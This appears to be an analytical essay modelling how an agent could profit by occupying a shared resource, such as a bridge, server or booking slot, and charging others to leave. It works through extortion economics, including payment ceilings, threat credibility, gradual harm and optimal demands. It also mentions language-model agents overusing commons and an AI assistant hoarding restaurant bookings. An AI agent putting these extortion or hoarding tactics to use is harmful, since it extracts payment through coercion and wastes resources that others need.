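# Occupying a shared resource to be paid for leaving it: models of extortion and holdout between agents

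## What does it mean to occupy a resource in order to be paid for leaving it?

In occupation for payment, an agent takes a shared resource it does not use, keeps others out and asks for money to leave. Suppose a warehouse robot with no errand of its own parks on a one-lane bridge. A second robot arrives with a parcel for the far side, and the parked robot offers to move if the second one pays. The parked robot gains from being on the bridge only if the other robot would rather pay than take the long way round. The parked robot is the occupier and the robot with the parcel is the user. Both are agents in the broad sense common in economics and computer science, where an agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, a firm or a program.

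No standard model covers the whole bridge case, but two bodies of work each cover part of it. Economists have studied sellers who withhold a plot of land until the price rises, and computer scientists have studied machines that queue for the same road.

### Obstruction and overuse

The bridge, like a server or a booking slot, is a non-depleting resource: use does not consume it, but only a limited number of agents can use it at once. Fishing does deplete a fish stock, because each fish one boat catches is no longer available to the others.

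Much of the recent work on language models and shared resources concerns overuse, as in a fishery. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes GovSim, a test in which groups of agents run by 15 language models fished a shared lake, grazed a common pasture and managed industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of those models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) also calculates what a single planner could do with the same resource, to check whether sustained use was possible.

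That yardstick isn't needed for the bridge, because even a year's occupation does not damage it. The other agents lose time, and the problem is solved if the occupier leaves, whereas in a fishery everyone would have to take less. A fishing crew harms other crews as a by-product of catching fish, but the occupier needs the harm, or at least the prospect of it, because the others would not pay to move a robot that wasn't in their way.

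*Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness* (2023) models such a resource formally. Each agent's request specifies the number of rounds K for which it needs the item and the value V it gets per round. The agent earns V times K if it holds the item for all K rounds, and nothing if it holds it for fewer. While it holds the item, nobody else can have it. In these terms, an occupier is an agent that requests a long K even though its V is zero.

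Engineers who run fleets of mobile robots call the physical part of this problem deadlock, in which vehicles block each other's paths and none can proceed. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) includes among the conditions for deadlock that a task has exclusive control of the resource it requires, and that nothing can take the resource away by force until the task is complete. The occupier relies on both. If two robots could pass on the bridge, or if a controller could order the parked one off, the occupier could not charge for leaving. But in a deadlock every vehicle is trying to move and all of them lose, whereas the occupier is willing to stand still as long as it expects to be paid.

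*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the hypothetical example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can choose one later and cancel the rest. This case is borderline because the assistant obstructs a non-depleting resource and harms other diners, but its owner does want a table and nobody has asked the diners for money. It would become occupation for payment if the assistant offered the spare bookings for sale.

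### Extortion, hold-up and holdout

Three older ideas sit close to this one, and their names invite confusion.

Extortion means obtaining payment by threatening to make another agent worse off than if the threatener had done nothing. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice says she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. She has no other interest in the advertisements. According to *Bribery versus Extortion* (2018), teaching material from the United Nations crime office (UNODC), a briber pays for better than fair treatment, while a victim of extortion pays to avoid worse than fair treatment.

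"Worse" than what, though? The essay *extortion and trade negotiations* makes everything hang on a default, meaning what would have happened had the extorter left things alone. It then asks for several conditions, and the bridge meets them all if the default is an empty bridge:

- The occupier likes payment best of all the outcomes.
- The user likes paying less than it would have liked a free crossing.
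- Staying on without payment is worse for the occupier than leaving, and worse than never having come.
- For the user, a blocked bridge is worse than the default.

The last condition distinguishes extortion from ordinary haggling, where the worst either side can do is walk away. The third condition is a problem for the occupier because it means the occupier would lose by carrying out the threat.

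People dispute the default. The essay's example is a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures of their meeting. This looks like blackmail until the photographer explains that the couple wandered into a shot of somebody else and that the fee is for suppressing it. Similarly, a robot that stopped on the bridge with a flat battery could ask for some payment for the trouble of moving. Where the rule is first come, first served, even a working robot might claim the bridge because it got there first. A fair test is whether the robot would be standing there if nobody could pay it, and the robot with no errand would not be.

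The harm also doesn't have to look like a punishment. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, analyse an extorter who demands a fee and, if the victim declines, rewards another player for a move that hurts the victim. In the bridge example, an agent could stay away from the bridge and promise to pay a third robot to park there if the victim refuses. The victim pays for the same reason as before. Ramírez and colleagues have to assume that the promise is binding, since the extorter gains nothing by honouring it once the victim has refused.

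Hold-up means demanding better terms from a partner after it has made an investment it cannot recover. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Holdups and Holdouts*, give the example of an American case from 1882. An ice company refused to deliver at the agreed price after a brewer had already made his summer beer, and he agreed to a higher price rather than lose the stock. He later refused to pay the increase, but the court upheld it on the grounds that a warm winter had unexpectedly raised the market price and the ice company needed the extra money to stay in business. Hold-up does harm by discouraging investment, since a brewer who expects it makes less beer.

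Holdout means refusing to give up one needed part in order to capture more of the value of the whole. For example, the owner of the last plot on the route of a new road might refuse to sell until the offer is far above what the plot is worth. The parts can also be something other than land, such as the scattered pieces of radio spectrum mentioned in *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements*. A companion paper, *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011), cites Steven Shavell's distinction between strategic holdouts and "honest" ones, who turn down an offer because the property is worth more than that to them.

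Hold-up and holdout can be hard to tell apart, as *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970) shows. Residents asked a court to shut a cement plant whose dust and noise had done them an estimated $185,000 of damage. Closing it would have meant losing over $45 million in assets and 300 jobs. If the court had given the residents the power to close the plant, they could have demanded far more than their losses to let it run. Some scholars call this hold-up, because the bargaining would have come after the owner had built the plant. Others call it holdout, because the owner would have needed every resident's consent. The court ordered damages and let the plant run.

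Occupation for payment is closest to extortion, since the occupier does something it would otherwise have no reason to do and the user would be better off if it had never turned up. It also resembles hold-up when the user has already driven to the foot of the bridge and would waste the trip by turning back. That raises what the user will pay, but the occupier doesn't depend on it, because a user who hears the demand before setting out still faces the longer road. Occupation resembles holdout in that the occupier refuses to release something another agent needs, and more so when several occupiers each hold a part. But the occupier gives up nothing of its own by leaving, whereas a landowner usually has the land for reasons that predate the developer, and the Boomer residents had real dust in their houses.

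### Agents that wait because they need the resource

*Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) sets out to classify the situations in which machines built by different, self-interested designers might have to negotiate. One of its examples is a shared resource, such as a communication line, a road or a bridge, that at most m agents can use at the same time. In each unit of time, an agent can Use the resource at a cost of 0, Wait for it at a cost of 1, or do nothing (NOP, short for "no operation") at a cost of 0. An agent reaches its goal when it has used the resource for the number of time units it needs and has stopped using it.

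Their worked case has three agents and a capacity of two. Agents 1 and 3 need two units of time each and agent 2 needs three. Here are two schedules that get everybody through:

| Time | Plan A: agent 1 | Plan A: agent 2 | Plan A: agent 3 | Plan B: agent 1 | Plan B: agent 2 | Plan B: agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Use | Use | Wait | Use | Wait | Use |
| 1 | Use | Use | Wait | Use | Wait | Use |
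| 2 | NOP | Use | Use | NOP | Use | NOP |
| 3 | NOP | NOP | Use | NOP | Use | NOP |
| 4 | NOP | NOP | NOP | NOP | Use | NOP |
| 5 | – | – | – | NOP | NOP | NOP |

Plan A finishes one time unit sooner, but the agents care only about their own costs, and the total cost is the same under both plans. Waiting costs agent 3 two units in plan A and agent 2 the same amount in plan B. No schedule can avoid this, because no agent can finish before time 2, so at times 0 and 1 there are three agents for two places and one of them has to wait.

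Zlotkin and Rosenschein had first measured an agent's benefit from a deal against what its goal would cost if it were alone in the world. Each of the three agents would have a cost of zero alone, so whoever waits ends up at −2 and should refuse the deal, and then nobody gets across. They fixed this by giving each goal a worth, w, which is the highest cost the agent would bear to achieve it. The benefit of a deal is then w minus the agent's cost under the deal. If agent 3's goal has a worth of 5, waiting two units leaves it with a benefit of 3 and it will wait, but with a worth of 1 its benefit would be −1 and it would rather give up.

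The worth of the user's goal matters for occupation because it limits what anyone can extract from the user, and the user has reason to hide it. In an example from Zlotkin and Rosenschein, two agents with goals worth 3 and 6 are moving blocks, and the work is split into one job that costs 2 and another that costs 6. To share the benefit equally, they draw lots for the jobs, with odds that give the first agent an expected cost of 2.5 and the second 5.5. The agent that values its goal more bears more of the expected cost, so both have an incentive to understate what their goals are worth.

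All the agents in this model queue because they need the resource, but under the model's costs an agent could also occupy it without needing it. On a bridge with room for one, an agent with no errand can choose Use instead of NOP at no extra cost, and each time unit it does so costs the agent behind it 1. It can't profit from this because the paper assumes that agents have no money or any other direct means of compensating each other. If they had money, an idle agent would have a reason to get on the bridge whenever it expected a payment larger than its costs.

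### Payoffs, equilibrium and side payments

An agent's payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for it, counting all its costs and the payments it receives. For example, a payoff can be the worth of a goal minus the cost of reaching it.

A side payment is a transfer between agents, promised or made in return for an action. It redistributes payoff without changing the total. *Pay to change lanes* (2019) applies the idea to automated cars. When car A pays car B to give way, the payment lowers A's payoff by exactly the amount it adds to B's.

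In *Multiagent Resource Allocation with Sharable Items*, Airiau and Endriss study resources that get slower as more agents join. In one version of their model, a newcomer needs the consent of the current users, who ask for compensation because an extra user slows them down. So a side payment for access to a shared resource can be innocent. An agent that occupies a resource in order to be paid for leaving asks for the same kind of payment without having suffered that loss.

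In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its behaviour while the others keep to theirs. Airiau and Endriss look for such equilibria in another version of the model, where agents can take and drop resources freely. An equilibrium there is an allocation in which no agent wants to take another resource or drop one it has. An agent with no use for a resource would drop it as soon as holding it cost anything, so an occupier that keeps it despite the cost must expect to be paid for leaving.

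Backward induction solves games in which agents move in turn by working out the best choice at the last move, then the best choice at the move before it given what will follow, and so on back to the start. Miceli and Segerson solve the hold-up problem this way. For example, suppose a cement plant would bring in 10, cost 4 to build and do the neighbours harm worth 4. It is worth building, since 10 is more than the combined cost and harm of 8. But suppose the owner must buy the neighbours' permission after building it. The 4 spent on building can no longer be recovered, so an agreement is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to the two sides together. If they split that equally, the neighbours get 4 for the harm plus 3, so the price is 7. The owner, deciding whether to build, can therefore expect 10 − 7 − 4 = −1 and does not build.

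Real players don't always reason like this. The Economics Network's *The hold-up problem* describes a classroom version of the hold-up game in which backward induction predicts behaviour well, and contrasts it with the ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject a small share, although by backward induction they should accept it. A demand for money on a bridge looks much like an ultimatum, so a human user might take the long way round even when paying would leave them better off.

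## When does seizing the resource pay?

Seizing a bridge is profitable if the user would pay more to get it back than the occupier expects to spend on taking and keeping it. Both amounts can be worked out with a small model built from standard parts. The value of a goal comes from Zlotkin and Rosenschein, the loss from a detour comes from research on computer networks, and the occupier's profit comes from the economics of ransomware and kidnapping.

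### The most the user would pay

Suppose crossing the open bridge costs the user c0 = 10, in time, fuel or whatever else it cares about, and the long way round costs c1 = 40. Delivering the parcel is worth w = 100 to the user, so it would accept a total cost of up to 100 before giving up.

Now the occupier asks for a payment p. If the user pays and crosses, its total cost is p + 10. If it refuses, it can take the detour for 40 or abandon the parcel, which is as bad for it as a cost of 100. It would take the detour, so it pays only if p + 10 is no more than 40. The payment ceiling, meaning the most the user would pay for release, is therefore 30. In general:

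v = min(w, c1) − c0

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers.

If the delivery were worth a million instead of 100, the ceiling would still be 30, because the user can take the detour for 40 without the occupier's help. The delivery's worth affects the ceiling only when it is less than the cost of the detour. If the detour cost 150, the user would give up the delivery rather than go round, so the ceiling would be 100 − 10 = 90. With the original detour and a parcel worth only 35, the ceiling would be 35 − 10 = 25.

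The difference c1 − c0 appears in network research as the value of a link. In *Vickrey Prices and Shortest Paths*, Hershberger and Suri consider a network whose links belong to different self-interested owners, and ask what each link is worth to somebody sending data by the cheapest route. They use a pricing rule from auction theory that pays the owner of a link on that route the cost of the best route without the link, minus the cost of the best route if the link were free. Auction theorists like this rule because owners can't raise the price by exaggerating their own costs. The formula doesn't include the goal's worth, so a link with no alternative would have an infinite price. In the bridge model, w keeps the price finite because the user goes home if crossing costs too much.

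Hershberger and Suri's main result is a fast algorithm for computing these prices. For networks with two-way links, it finds all the prices in time that grows no faster than that of a single route search. The obvious method is slower because it deletes each link on the cheapest route in turn and searches again each time. They intended the algorithm for honest pricing, but an occupier with a map of the network could use it to find the most lucrative link to occupy.

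In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, two cars approaching an intersection can tell from their lanes where each wants to go, but neither can see how much the other cares about getting there. An occupier likewise can't see w, the value of the delivery to the user. But when the map has a short detour, the occupier only needs to know that w is above 40. The user gains nothing by pretending to care slightly less about the delivery unless it convinces the occupier that the delivery is worth less than the detour costs.

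All these costs are counted from the moment of the demand. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) makes the same distinction for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In its model, an attacked organisation loses T from the interruption to its business, whether it pays or not. If it refuses to pay, it also loses data worth L/b, where L measures the potential loss and b is the effort the organisation put into backups. It therefore pays if the ransom is no more than L/b, and T doesn't affect the decision. Backups play the same role as the detour, and doubling the effort put into them halves the maximum ransom the attacker can charge.

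By the same logic, an hour the user has already spent waiting at the bridge doesn't raise the ceiling, but distance already driven can. Suppose the detour starts back at the depot, and the user has covered 4 of the 10 it takes to cross. It now needs 6 more by the bridge but 44 by the detour, because it has to drive back first. The ceiling therefore rises from 30 to 38. This is the hold-up element in the bridge case, and it gives the occupier a reason to keep quiet until the user arrives.

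The ceiling of 30 also assumes that payment frees the bridge. In *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017) make a victim's willingness to pay depend partly on trust. A victim who values her files at $1,000 may be willing to pay nothing if she doesn't expect to get them back. The paper estimates a recovery rate of about 65% for Cryptolocker, a major ransomware family that appeared in 2013. If the user thought the occupier had a 65% chance of moving after payment, and would have to take the detour if it didn't, the ceiling would fall to 0.65 × 30 = 19.5.

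### The least the occupier needs

The occupier's side has more numbers in it. Getting onto the bridge costs it s = 5, once. Staying there costs h = 2 per period, which covers fuel, wear and anything the robot could have earned elsewhere, and it expects to stay for T = 3 periods. The user pays with probability q. Finally, f is the expected penalty, meaning the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. The occupier's expected profit is:

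qp − s − hT − f

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the payment floor, the smallest payment at which seizing the resource was worth its expected cost:

(s + hT + f) / q

Suppose first that the user is certain to pay an acceptable demand (q = 1) and that there is no penalty (f = 0). The floor is then 5 + 2 × 3 = 11. Seizing can pay only if the floor is below the ceiling, which is 30 here. The occupier can gain between 0 and 19, depending on what payment between 11 and 30 the two agents settle on.

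Laszka and colleagues give their attacker a payoff of the same form. It earns the ransom times the expected number of victims who pay, minus the cost of its effort and the fixed cost of developing the software. Staying out earns zero, so the attacker stays out whenever its best attack would lose money.

The floor applies before the occupier moves. Once the robot is on the bridge, it has already spent the 5, so whether it would stay after a refusal is a separate question.

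For some resources the floor is close to zero. If holding the resource is free, as in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's model, and taking it is also free, then without a penalty any user with a worse alternative would be worth blocking. A program that grabs booking slots is close to this case, since a few requests to a website cost almost nothing. The main thing that could raise its floor is f.

What goes into f needs some care, because catching the occupier and returning the money is not enough. The evidence for this comes from a model of kidnapping that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1976, which Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set out and extend. In Selten's version the police catch the kidnapper with some fixed probability, call it g. If they catch him after he has released the hostage, the family gets its ransom back and he suffers a penalty X. The family's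 loss if the hostage dies is W, and a number a between 0 and 1 measures how readily the kidnapper would kill over a low offer, even against his own interest. His best demand is:

aW / ((1 + a)(1 − g))

So better policing raises the ransom, because the family is more likely to recover the money and is willing to hand over more of it. But the kidnapper keeps the ransom only with probability 1 − g, so his expected takings are aW/(1 + a), which doesn't depend on the chance of capture. That chance still affects his expected penalty, gX, and kidnapping pays if aW/(1 + a) is greater than gX.

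The same thing happens on the bridge. If the occupier has a 20% chance of being caught and made to refund the user, the user expects to lose only 80% of what it pays. Its ceiling therefore rises to 37.5, and the occupier can still expect to keep up to 0.8 × 37.5 = 30, so its best possible profit stays at 19. A fine of 50 on top of the refund makes f equal to 10 and cuts that profit to 9, and a fine of 100 eliminates it. The refund alone leaves the profit unchanged only if the user anticipates it correctly. If the user doesn't consider the refund and pays at most 30, the occupier can expect to keep only 24, and the refund does reduce its profit.

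### Changing one number at a time

The occupier has a comfortable margin in the running example, but small changes can eliminate it. Each row below changes only one thing in the example. The last column shows the occupier's expected profit if it could charge the full ceiling.

| Change | Ceiling | Floor | Highest expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| The goal is worth 1,000 | 30 | 11 | 19 |
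| The detour costs 20 | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| The user pays half the time (q = 0.5) | 30 | 22 | 4 |
| Two interchangeable bridges to block | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Three interchangeable bridges to block | 30 | 33 | −3 |

A detour at 20 ends the scheme even though it still costs twice as much as the bridge, because any alternative that costs the user less than 11 more than crossing is enough. The length of the wait matters less than the price of the detour. Each extra period on the bridge costs the occupier 2, so it could plan to wait 12 periods and still come out ahead at a payment of 30.

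Spare units also limit what the occupier can charge, because they give the user a better detour. If an identical second bridge stands next to the first and only one is blocked, the user can cross the other for the same 10 and will pay the occupier nothing. Blocking both takes a second robot and raises the occupier's cost from 11 to 22. The user still needs only one bridge, so it will pay no more than 30 in total. Blocking three bridges costs 33, which is more than the user would pay.

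Spare servers or booking slots protect the user only if holding each one costs the occupier something substantial. At 11 per unit, blocking 50 identical servers would cost 550, and nobody would do that to be paid 30. But if holding a booking slot costs 0.1, an occupier can take 50 of them for 5.

The rows for q = 0.5 and for two bridges have the same floor, but the occupier does worse at q = 0.5. There it spends 11 on one bridge and collects 30 only half the time, for an expected payment of 15, whereas with two bridges it spends 22 and is certain to be paid. The lowest q at which the scheme can break even is 11/30, or about 37%.

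Ransomware victims pay less often than that. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues cite a 2016 survey of British computer users in which 26% of infected victims said they had paid, and an earlier survey about Cryptolocker in which the figure was around 35%. At either rate the robot on the bridge would lose money, even if everyone who paid handed over the full 30. Ransomware gangs can profit at such rates because one piece of software attacks many machines. In Hernandez-Castro and colleagues' profit formula, the gang bears the fixed cost of running the malware once, however many victims there are, whereas the robot spends 11 on every stay. The robot would do better on a busier bridge if several users arrived during the same stay and each paid to be let through.

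So far q has been fixed, but it depends on how much the occupier demands. Suppose half the users have a ceiling of 30, the other half know a shortcut that reduces theirs to 20, and the occupier can't tell them apart. If it demands 20, everybody pays and it nets 9. If it demands 30, half of them drive off and it expects to net only 4, so it should demand 20. The attacker in Laszka and colleagues' model faces the same choice when it sets a ransom for two groups of organisations. Its best ransom is the most that either the better-protected group or the other group would pay, depending on the groups' sizes and how exposed they are.

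When there are many kinds of victim, the attacker has to find the best price by trial and error. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues give the example of a gang that charges $300, spends $10 handling each payment and finds that 40% of victims pay. It makes $290 × 0.4 = $116 per victim attacked. If it tries $350 and 30% pay, it makes $102 and should lower its price. If 35% pay, it makes $119 and should try a higher one. They also show that when the number of payers falls in a straight line as the ransom rises, fewer than half of the victims pay the most profitable ransom. An occupier that most users refuse to pay may therefore have set its price correctly, provided that the payments it does receive cover its costs.

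### What occupation wastes

The payment moves money from the user to the occupier, but neither agent recovers the costs of occupation. In the table, the user's gain is the value of its goal minus everything it spends, and the occupier's gain is what it collects minus its costs.

| Outcome | User's gain | Occupier's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody occupies the bridge | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| The user pays 20 | 70 | 9 | 79 |
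| The user pays 30 | 60 | 19 | 79 |
| The user refuses and takes the detour | 60 | −11 | 49 |

The combined payoff is 79 at either payment, 11 less than with an open bridge. The occupier spent that 11 on getting to the bridge and sitting there, which benefited neither agent. If they take three periods to agree and each period of waiting costs the user 1, the total drops by another 3. The loss is much larger if the user refuses to pay, because the user then spends an extra 30 on the long road and the occupier has still spent its 11.

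The waste can grow until it nearly equals the payment. Suppose the occupier must race other robots to seize the bridge, so that seizing it costs 23 instead of 5. The floor is now 29. Occupation is still profitable at a price of 30, but the occupier spends 29 to make a profit of 1. Anything the losers of the race spent adds to the waste.

Users can also waste resources by defending themselves. Suppose the user can spend 15 per trip to keep open a shorter detour that costs only 20 to travel. The ceiling falls to 10, so no occupier comes and the user crosses the bridge as usual. The user's total cost is 25, compared with 30 for paying 10 to cross and 20 to an occupier. But the 15 spent on the unused detour is more than the 11 the occupier would have wasted. If the upkeep were above 20, the user would be better off paying the occupier. Fang, Xu and Zhao (2020) reach a similar conclusion about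 backups in *Should the Ransomware be Paid?*, using a model where neither hacker nor victim has full information: depending on its cost, a backup option doesn't always benefit the victim.

### Users that never trade their goal for money

The model gives the user's goal a finite value, so above some price the user would rather abandon the parcel. But designers may program a robot to finish a task as cheaply as it can without setting a price above which it should give up.

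*Endogenous games with goals* (Turrini, 2016) gives a theory of such agents. Each agent has a goal that some outcomes satisfy, and each outcome also has an ordinary payoff, such as energy or money. The agent prefers any outcome that satisfies its goal to any that doesn't, whatever the payoffs. It uses payoffs only to choose between outcomes that both satisfy the goal or both fail it. One of Turrini's examples is a drone ordered to destroy an enemy headquarters. The drone picks the plan with the fewest casualties, but no number of casualties would make it call off the attack.

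His main example has two robots, Ann and Bob, and a block too heavy for either to lift or move alone. Ann wants the block lifted and moved to the left. Bob only wants to try to lift it. Trying to lift the block takes 5 units of energy for Ann and 10 for Bob. Once it is up, trying to move it takes 3 for Ann and 10 for Bob.

Left to themselves, Ann and Bob fail. Bob will try to lift the block because that satisfies his goal, but he won't spend another 10 on moving it because he doesn't care where it is. Ann foresees this and saves her energy by doing nothing, since she won't get what she wants either way. Bob then spends 10 pulling at a block that doesn't move.

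Turrini then connects the robots by an energy channel, through which each can make a binding promise to cover part of the energy the other uses if a particular outcome occurs. Ann offers Bob 20 units for helping to move the block, and both robots then lift and move it. Bob uses 20 and gets it all back, while Ann uses 5 + 3 + 20 = 28. She used nothing before, but she prefers this outcome because the block is where she wants it.

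But Ann has overpaid. The move costs Bob only 10, so he is indifferent at an offer of 10 and strictly prefers to help at any higher offer. An offer of 20 is therefore not an equilibrium, because Ann could offer less and Bob would still help. Turrini shows that an offer of exactly 10 can be part of one, with Bob helping despite his indifference. Ann then spends 18.

Ann can't lift the block alone, so she has no alternative to Bob's help, and no price would make her prefer to leave the block where it is. If Bob had named the price, only her battery would have limited what he could demand. Turrini allows for such limits by restricting the promises an agent can make.

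The bridge model needs only one change to accommodate a user like Ann. Let B be its budget, out of which it must cover its travel and any payment. An agent of this kind has no finite goal worth, and B takes the place of w:

v = min(B, c1) − c0

With the usual detour of 40 and a budget of 300, the ceiling is 30, the same as for an ordinary user. The occupier gains nothing from the robot's commitment to its goal, because the robot would take the detour rather than pay more than 30. But suppose a flood closes the long road and the detour now costs 500. An ordinary user that values the delivery at 100 would pay at most 90 and otherwise go home. The goal-directed robot can't afford the detour and won't go home, so it would pay up to 290. If a designer gives a delivery robot a large battery or an open credit line, and no instruction about when to give up, the size of that budget can set the price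 an occupier charges.

Turrini's agents differ from ordinary agents with a very large w, because a large enough promised payment would outweigh any fixed w. He adds a bonus to the payoff of every outcome that satisfies the goal, large enough to rank it above every outcome that doesn't. He recalculates this bonus whenever promised payments change the payoffs, so no promise can outweigh the goal.

In ordinary games with three or more agents, every equilibrium in which the agents don't randomise can remain stable even if they are allowed to promise each other money beforehand. Turrini proves that this fails for agents with goals. In his counterexample, an agent whose goal is unmet has enough resources to outbid whatever the others have promised one another. It keeps compensating them until they act as it wants, so the original equilibrium is no longer stable.

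The theory also applies to whichever robot is on the bridge. A robot that needs the bridge for its own goal might sell its turn and cross later, but it would not sell the crossing itself at any price. The robot with no errand has no such limit. In the 2013 preprint of *Endogenous games with goals*, Turrini remarks that a goal-directed agent does not automatically respond to incentives as an economic actor would. If a designer made collecting a payment the robot's goal, the payment floor would no longer restrain it. The robot would look for the cheapest bridge to block, but if it could only get paid by blocking three bridges at a cost of 33, it would do so for a payment of 30, or even 1.

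## Why would the user believe that the occupier will stay?

The user would pay up to 30 because a blocked bridge forces it to take the detour. But once the robot with no errand knows that the user won't pay, its best option is to drive away, because it can't recover the 5 it spent getting there and each further period of blocking costs it another 2.

Suppose the user is already waiting when the occupier arrives, and the occupier makes a single demand for 20. If the user refuses, the occupier can leave at once, and the user crosses as usual. It can also carry out its threat and stay for three periods, and the user takes the detour.

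| Outcome | User's gain | Occupier's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The occupier never comes | 90 | 0 |
| The user pays 20 | 70 | 15 |
| The user refuses and the occupier leaves | 90 | −5 |
| The user refuses and the occupier stays | 60 | −11 |

Payment leaves the occupier with 15 here, instead of the 9 calculated earlier, because it doesn't spend three periods waiting for its money.

Backward induction begins with the occupier's last choice. The occupier prefers −5 to −11, so it leaves. The user foresees this and refuses, since 90 is better than 70. The occupier foresees the refusal and never goes to the bridge. A smaller demand wouldn't help, because the user would refuse to pay even 1.

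There is also a Nash equilibrium in which the user pays. If the occupier plans to stay after a refusal, paying 20 is the user's best reply, and because the user pays, the occupier never has to carry out its plan. Game theorists usually discard this equilibrium because the occupier would abandon the plan if the user refused. They look instead for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no agent would want to change its behaviour at any point in the game, including points the agents never reach. In the usual terminology, a threat isn't credible if carrying it out would be against the threatener's interest. *Credible Threats* (2025) describes this terminology before proposing its own.

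*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) reaches the same result for threats in general. In the paper's model, the threatener can't commit to carrying out the threat if the target refuses to pay, or to holding back if the target pays. If carrying out the threat would cost the threatener anything, it can't extract any money.

The occupier loses the 5 it has already spent whether it stays or leaves, so that spending doesn't affect its choice and isn't evidence that it is serious about staying. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) treats the cost of breaking into a company's network in the same way. Attackers may spend weeks breaking in, but the paper leaves that cost out of its model of the negotiation because by then it affects only the attacker's net profit.

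### What could make staying worthwhile

Money spent in advance helps the occupier if it reduces the cost of staying later. Suppose the robot could pay 6 for a non-refundable three-period parking permit instead of paying the holding cost. It would still spend 11 in total, but staying after a refusal would cost nothing extra. A booking slot that costs nothing to keep is similar. This credibility is weak, because the occupier would do equally well by leaving, and the user might guess that it will.

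The user may also not know what the occupier has spent. *Credible threats in extortion* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 1997) models a gang whose victims are uncertain about its up-front investment. With few potential victims, the only equilibrium has no extortion. With many, that equilibrium disappears, and the remaining ones involve both extortion and some expected loss from violence.

An occupier with some use for the bridge has a better reason to stay. If the parked robot gets a radio signal there worth 3 per period, it gains 1 per period after its holding cost, so its threat to stay is credible. But its promise to leave is no longer credible, because it would still rather stay after taking the money. Shavell and Spier find that when a threatener gains from carrying out its threat and the game has a known last period, it carries out the threat and the victim pays nothing. If the game has no last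 period, the victim may pay in instalments, and the prospect of the next instalment keeps the threatener from acting. On the bridge, it would be simpler to have a third party, trusted by both robots, hold the payment until the occupier has left.

A costly exit has much the same effect, but only if waiting avoids the cost. If reversing off the bridge costs 8 now and will still cost 8 in three periods, the occupier saves nothing by staying. A booking slot may have a cancellation fee of 8, but the booking eventually expires. If keeping it until then costs 6, the occupier will keep it rather than cancel. To profit from selling its departure, the occupier must be paid more than 13, which covers the 5 for seizing the slot and the 8 for cancelling. The user should again pay only on cancellation, or the occupier could take the money and keep the slot.

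An occupier that expects to meet more users may also stay to protect its reputation, accepting a loss now so that those users don't learn to refuse to pay.

It also matters whether the occupier can carry out its threat gradually. Shavell and Spier assume that a threatener can carry out its threat only once. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) shows that a threatener who can inflict harm a little at a time, or take a visible step that risks disaster, may extract almost everything the victim has to lose, even when the disaster would hurt both.

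One historical example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret papers about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. He demanded money and permission to stay in England. Publishing all the papers could have made him a hated traitor in both countries, so the French court didn't take him seriously. He then published a pamphlet with small extracts and hints, and the king gave him an allowance and let him stay.

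An occupier could do something similar with a server that its user needs continuously, blocking it for one minute whenever a payment is late. The occupier loses little by doing this, and it is willing to accept the loss if the user then starts paying again. If the occupier let a late payment pass, the user would conclude that it could stop paying altogether.

This works only if there is no known last dose of harm. Schwarz and Sonin note that if the threatener can inflict harm only a fixed number of times, the victim pays nothing in any subgame perfect equilibrium. For example, the robot that can stay for at most three periods wouldn't spend 2 on the third period after a refusal, so its threat in the second period is empty too, and so is its threat in the first. Even without a last period, there is another equilibrium in which the victim never pays, so the model shows only that extortion by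 small doses is possible.

### Occupiers that might stay against their own interest

The kidnapper in Selten's *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976) has the same difficulty as the robot. Killing the hostage earns him nothing, and if the police catch him, his penalty is at least as heavy as if he had released the hostage. If he considered only his own payoff, he would release the hostage even without a ransom. Selten makes the threat believable by assuming that the kidnapper sometimes acts against his interest.

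The kidnapper demands D and the family offers C, which can be anything from nothing to the full demand. Iqbal and colleagues give the probability that he then kills the hostage in a non-rational reaction as:

α = a(1 − C/D)

Here a is the same number between 0 and 1 as in the ransom formula. The risk α is zero if the family offers the full demand, a/2 if it offers half, and a if it offers nothing.

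On the bridge, the non-rational reaction would be to stay after a low offer. Let a = 0.5, with the user's loss from a blocked bridge at 30 as usual and no risk of punishment. The user weighs a larger payment against a smaller chance of having to take the detour. Selten's solution then gives these results:

| Demand | User's best offer | Chance that the occupier stays | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
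| 10 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 37.5% | 3.1 |
| 30 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Asking for more than 10 brings in less money. The best demand is aW/(1 + a), the earlier formula for the ransom without the police, where W is the user's loss of 30. Since a is below 1, the best demand is always less than 15. Even an occupier almost certain to stay if it gets nothing can therefore obtain less than half the payment ceiling, because the user can remove much of the risk with a partial offer. If the occupier has also waited three periods for a user to arrive, it needs 11 to cover its costs, so a must be at least 0.58.

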